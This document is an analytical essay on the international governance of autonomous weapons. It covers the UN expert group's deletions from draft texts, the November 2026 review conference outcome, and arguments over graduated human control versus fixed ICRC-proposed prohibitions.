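| Number of attacks | States should limit it | Removed |
| Changes to the mission after launch | Significant ones need human intervention | Removed |
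| Modified targeting functions | States should review them | Removed |
| Making or stockpiling weapons that cannot comply with IHL | States to refrain, with narrow exceptions | Removed |
| Ethical considerations | Chain of command gives them due regard | Removed |

The ICRC had already complained in August that the draft then under discussion had dropped another limit, which allowed autonomous weapons to target only objects that are military by nature.

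The final report, like the December draft, also does not contain the words "predictable", "reliable", "traceable" or "explainable". The June draft had required states to be able to predict, rely on, trace and explain a weapon's operation adequately. A United Nations transcript records that in one revision the Chair dropped "adequate" as ambiguous and extended the clause to the weapon's effects. But Russia, India and Israel objected in September that the meaning of terms such as traceability was unclear.

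A representative of the University of Nottingham answered with definitions, including one of predictability as reliably anticipating a weapon's outputs, behaviour and performance in foreseeable conditions of use. Turkey replied that absolute predictability was an unrealistic standard for systems that learn, and Pakistan pointed out that nobody was asking for it. In a paper summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Liivoja on Predictability in the Governance of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the legal scholar Rain Liivoja notes that the group has repeatedly considered "adequately predictable" without agreeing on it, and that national policies largely avoid the term.

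This deletion is the most damaging one for graduated oversight, which relies on evidence of reliability to justify looser supervision. Without a shared duty to provide that evidence, a government can argue that control depends on context and loosen it without showing that the weapon is reliable enough.

NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026), which summarises Washington Post reporting, adds that US and Russian diplomats removed a provision requiring humans to verify AI-identified targets before a strike. The closest equivalent in the December draft, human assessment of legal obligations within the chain of command, was less direct.

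Delegations also disagreed over the order of the words "human", "judgment" and "control". Pakistan had explained in 2025 that judgement means answering questions such as whether a target is lawful and whether the expected civilian harm is excessive, while control means being able to act on the answers by starting an attack, stopping it or changing its target. Human Rights Watch wanted the word "human" attached to both, so that "control" could not be read as something a machine might exercise. Greece preferred the older wording but accepted "control and human judgment", according to a United Nations transcript, because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. That reading is sensible, but a government that wanted looser limits could still argue that the control need not be human.

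### The November 2026 review conference

The report had no legal force, and the convention's review conference in Geneva had to decide what to do with it. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiating a treaty, including 70 parties to the convention, a majority of its members. By the middle of the conference the figure had reached 98, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

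Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the CCW committee, proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028, ending with a draft protocol. Seven countries had wanted to finish a year earlier.

The convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. In Løvold's account of the conference, Russia held up the agenda on the first day, and by Thursday evening the central parts of the proposal were in square brackets, the usual mark of disagreement. On Friday the supporters of a treaty began to make concessions. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning they offered to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate"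 had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone.

The states left open whether the instrument will be binding. Løvold favours a treaty and blames the outcome on Russia and the United States, as does JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Anyone setting up a graduated scheme now should expect no binding international minimum for some years. The December 2025 draft, although superseded, is a better checklist than the report the states adopted.

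### Who may choose the form of control

The United States would leave the choice to each state, within IHL. Earlier in the talks it told the group that human control was a new term and not a requirement of IHL, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. It also argued that states understand the term differently, so a single standard based on it would leave more room for interpretation. It wanted the group to set out core legal requirements and specific measures for meeting them. The objection to vague wording is reasonable, since an inspector can check a time limit more easily than a general term like "human control". But in September the United States helped to remove some of the specific measures.

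Turkey's position is the most explicit. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey put on record on the last day that references to control and human judgment "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL". In its view, these references should not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Turkey also held that a weapon may act autonomously within mission limits a human has already authorised, for instance to protect itself, which would permit level 5.

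In September Russia opposed the shared tests of explainability and traceability, and in November it opposed any mention of prohibitions. In practice, both positions leave each government to decide for itself.

Austria wanted an outer limit that applied to everyone. Israel and the United States objected to the clause on effects that nobody can anticipate and limit. The US delegation called it redundant because another provision already required compliance with the law. Israel argued that the law requires a reasonable effort to assess harm from the information available, but does not make the lawful use of a weapon depend on foreseeing its effects. Austria replied that the clause had long been in the text without objection from any delegation and fully reflected existing law. The US and Israeli objections conflict, since a clause that merely repeats the law adds no new condition. In any case,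 commanders can't assess proportionality for a weapon whose effects they cannot foresee.

The ICRC accepts that much about control should vary with the mission, but wants bans that no government can adjust. Human Rights Watch takes a similar position in *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), its speech to the group. It asked states to keep four components of control: oversight by a responsible chain of command, limits on the operation, human authority over any change of target or mission, and the ability to deactivate the weapon. A state could set those limits differently for a gun at sea and a munition on land, but could not remove them.

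In March 2026, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots asked the group to treat the draft's provisions on reviews, testing and training as the basis for legal rules. It recommended deleting the words that separate those provisions from states' legal obligations (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). It has also called for rules that reject "the automation of killing" (Stop Killer Robots, 2025), which an adjustable scale cannot do by itself.

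These governments and campaigners therefore disagree less about whether control should vary than about who may vary it and how far.

### Whether a machine may choose whom to kill

Some people believe that no record, however good, could justify letting a machine choose whom to kill. Futurism reports that Asaro told the BBC that machines are not moral agents and so cannot be responsible for decisions of life and death. The UN Secretary-General has called lethal autonomous weapons "morally repugnant" since 2018, according to UNODA's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. On this view, it is wrong for a machine to choose to kill even a legitimate target, so testing is irrelevant, and a munition that errs once in a million attacks is as objectionable as one that errs once in ten.

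One reply is that armies have long killed people whom nobody individually selected, but the precedent is only partial. A shell kills whoever is standing where it lands, at a place and time the gunners chose. A weapon that hunts people applies a description, such as "person carrying a rifle", to individuals nobody has considered. This difference is smaller when the weapon searches one trench for five minutes than when it searches a city for a day.

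The stronger reply is that a fixed rule could lead to more civilian deaths. Scientific American's *Don't Let Robots Pull the Trigger* describes and disputes military planners' argument that autonomous weapons could be more precise and reduce casualties. Suppose that in 1,000 comparable attacks, soldiers choosing targets unaided would make 30 wrongful engagements and the weapon alone would make 10. A rule that forced the army to rely on the soldiers would cause 20 more wrongful engagements, and its defenders would have to explain to the victims' families why human mistakes were preferable.

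However, most proposals for a fixed minimum would let the army use the weapon and have a person approve its choices. If that person can only refuse attacks and never add any, approval cannot push the number of wrongful engagements above 10, unless the delay lets the scene change before the weapon fires. It may well bring the number down. Approval costs lives in three other situations:

- Nobody can decide quickly enough, and the target is something like an incoming missile.
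- The radio link fails, and the commander turns to a cruder weapon.
- The person wrongly refuses, and the enemy launcher that escapes goes on to kill people.

*The trouble with trying to ban 'killer robots'* (World Economic Forum, 2017) gives the clearest example of the first. People cannot react fast enough to protect a vehicle from an anti-tank rocket, so armies use automatic systems to shoot the rocket down. Because these systems fire at munitions, a rule against targeting people would not affect them, but a rule requiring human approval for every shot would make them useless.

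For weapons that target people, the claim that machines make fewer errors than soldiers remains unproven. No army appears to have published error rates for soldiers and autonomous weapons doing the same task in the same conditions. If the claim becomes true, anyone defending a ban on grounds of dignity would have to accept openly that more people would die under it. Test results cannot settle whether dignity justifies those deaths, so a state that accepts the dignity objection needs a rule that stays the same whatever the results are.

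### When nobody is to blame

Suppose officials approve a munition with a rate of one wrongful engagement per 1,000 attacks. On a clear day, while running the approved software, the munition hits a bus inside the approved area. The testers reported their results honestly and the commander followed the order. War crimes generally require intent or, on some readings, recklessness, and nobody here showed either. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that responsibility and accountability are possible only where there is meaningful human control.

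Supporters of graduated oversight can reply that the scheme leaves a better record of who made each decision than most attacks do. A named official accepted the error rate, another approved the use, and a commander ordered the launch. Under the December draft, too, responsibility stays with people and states at all times and cannot be transferred to machines. Ordinary weapons also cause deaths for which nobody is guilty, as when a shell falls short because of a faulty charge.

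The comparison with a faulty shell is imperfect because the shell malfunctioned, whereas the munition misclassified the bus while doing its normal job of identifying tanks. No human ever judged the bus to be a tank. Dividing the decisions among a dozen officials may also leave each with too small a share to feel answerable. It would help if one senior official signed for the accepted error rate and answered for it publicly when someone died, and if victims could claim compensation without proving fault.

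The scheme must also avoid the opposite failure of blaming the most junior person involved. If an operator had 8 seconds for a check that takes 20, the officer who set that pace should answer for the result.

Horan, Ellison and Spangenberg (2026), in *Human Responsibility and Accountability*, also find that the September report places few direct obligations on the companies that develop autonomous functions. They call for continuous legal review of materially modified systems, a kind of review the report no longer mentions. Until international rules cover suppliers, governments have to impose obligations on them through contracts and national law. The loss of the word "traceable" makes this harder. The head of PEACEMOMO, a South Korean peace group that attended the talks, told Hankyoreh 21 that the loss weakens the basis for working out what went wrong after an accident.

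### States grading their own weapons

A government that wants looser control can get it by guessing optimistically at the share of objects that are real targets, without falsifying a test. Nobody outside the planning staff would see the change. For the munition in the earlier worked example, if there are no warning signs, raising the assumed share from one object in 50 to one in ten lowers the required control from choosing among targets to approving each one.

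International rules currently do little to prevent weapons from being graded too generously. Turkey stated in September that each state should conduct legal reviews under its own obligations, and that nothing in the report should require anyone to share source code or training data. Keeping a weapon's weaknesses secret from the enemy also hides generous grading.

The best reply is that someone must also judge compliance with a fixed rule. If a treaty required "meaningful" human control, each government would decide whether its own control was meaningful. It would probably judge itself as generously as it would under the scale, so replacing the scale with such a rule would gain nothing.

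Some fixed rules, however, are easier to check. A captured weapon may contain evidence that its makers broke a ban on targeting people, just as drone wreckage from Zaporizhzhia contained readable target code. Wreckage cannot show whether an operator had eight seconds or 30, or whether staff honestly estimated the traffic. This advantage is limited because the next drone may be encrypted and a software update can add a new mode in minutes.

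The remedies within a graduated scheme are independent graders and published thresholds, but the recent cuts to the Pentagon's test office and civilian harm programme show how easily a government can remove such checks. This objection has the weakest answer of the four, because the safeguards depend on the government they are meant to restrain.

### Pressure to loosen control

Even honest officials work under pressure from commanders, suppliers and the enemy. An army that is losing will want faster weapons, and jamming will push it towards ones that need no radio link. If its opponent stops requiring human approval, continuing to require it may look like a handicap.

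A faster pace of targeting can weaken human control even if the rules stay the same. According to NV's summary of a Washington Post report, US forces used an Anthropic chatbot to identify nearly 1,000 strike targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, or about one every minute and a half. Several people could share the checking, and the chatbot was proposing targets to human planners, not choosing them as an autonomous weapon would. But commanders who come to expect this rate will be reluctant to slow it for careful approval.

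The UN text became less strict under pressure. The 2024 version prohibited operating autonomous weapons without appropriate human control, but the 2026 report included no limit on the number of attacks.

A graduated scheme can resist some of this by demanding much more evidence for loosening oversight than for tightening it, letting permissions expire, and keeping commanders from approving exceptions for themselves. It also gives a commander in an emergency a lawful way to ask for more freedom. An absolute rule offers no such option, so the commander may break it.

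However, each small step down a scale is easier to defend than breaking a ban. Going from level 3 to level 4 for one weapon, in one theatre, for 90 days sounds modest, and so does the next extension. Under a ban, a government has to say openly that it is abandoning a commitment. Governments sometimes do this, as Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states did in 2025 when they gave notice that they were leaving the treaty against anti-personnel mines because they feared Russia. A ban makes the loosening of oversight slower and visible, but cannot rule it out.

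### Fixed prohibitions with graduated control above them

The combined position excludes some decisions from the scheme and grades the rest. The ICRC's working paper of August 2026 proposes two provisions that would exclude decisions in this way. The first prohibits developing or using autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. The second restricts autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. The ICRC also wanted to keep the general ban on attacks whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit. Human Rights Watch also supports extending the prohibitions to weapons that target people.

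The ICRC's two provisions would apply to the uses discussed so far roughly as follows. The last column uses ICRAC's levels and assumes that the weapon has passed its tests.

| Autonomous use | Fixed rule | Graduated control |
|---|---|---|
| Sentry gun that fires at people | Prohibited | None available |
| Munition that clears a trench of soldiers | Prohibited | None available |
| Drone that picks something to hit at a petrol station | Prohibited, since the station is not military by nature | None available |
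| Munition that attacks armoured vehicles beside a busy road | Permitted | Level 2 or 3, depending on traffic and jamming |
| Ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles | Permitted | Level 4 on the open sea |

The ICRC's case for the first ban rests on risk as well as ethics. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a significant danger of unlawful attacks, including on wounded or surrendering soldiers. As an example of the danger to civilians, Hankyoreh 21 describes software trained to recognise riflemen that might learn to look for anyone holding a long thin object, and attack someone with an umbrella or crutches. The ICRC adds that police forces, armed groups and criminals might acquire these weapons. Police may use force only as a last resort, and a sensor that detects a person cannot establish that no other option remains. After the review conference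 failed to agree on prohibitions, the ICRC called for the ban again in a post on its law blog, *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026).

There is a good argument for this ban that doesn't depend on dignity. Testers who grade honestly could very rarely justify loose control of a weapon that targets people, because they can't measure how it would treat every form of surrender, injury or disguise. The ban therefore removes few uses that a careful scheme would have allowed, and it protects against careless or dishonest grading. The same reasoning favours allowing a ship's missile defence, because good evidence is easier to get and sailors would die if it were banned.

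The rule protects an infantryman but not a tank driver, which will seem odd to anyone who thinks that machines must never decide to kill. The distinction makes more sense as a rule about reliable identification and surrender than as a rule about dignity. The rule also has a military drawback, because an army that cannot send an autonomous weapon into a trench may have to send soldiers, or a remotely piloted vehicle that jamming can disable.

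The UN description includes weapons whose autonomous mode is not in use. Read literally, the ICRC's second provision would therefore stop a pilot from using such a drone against a bridge, because a bridge is not military by nature. The restriction should apply only when the drone chooses its own targets. For weapons that target people, the stricter reading, which applies even when the autonomous mode is off, is better because it keeps that mode out of the design, so a commander under pressure cannot switch it on.

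Supporters still have to decide whether weapons that attack objects need their own fixed minimum of oversight. The Secretary-General wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that function without human control or oversight, and a UN official told the expert group that human judgment and control "must be retained in every use of force", according to a United Nations transcript. If human control means that someone must be able to intervene during the attack, the minimum is level 4, and munitions that operate out of contact are unlawful even over an empty sea. If limits set before launch count as control, level 5 is still allowed in a few closely confined uses. A state can adopt either version without waiting for the convention's members to agree on an instrument, and should record its choice before it tests its first weapon.
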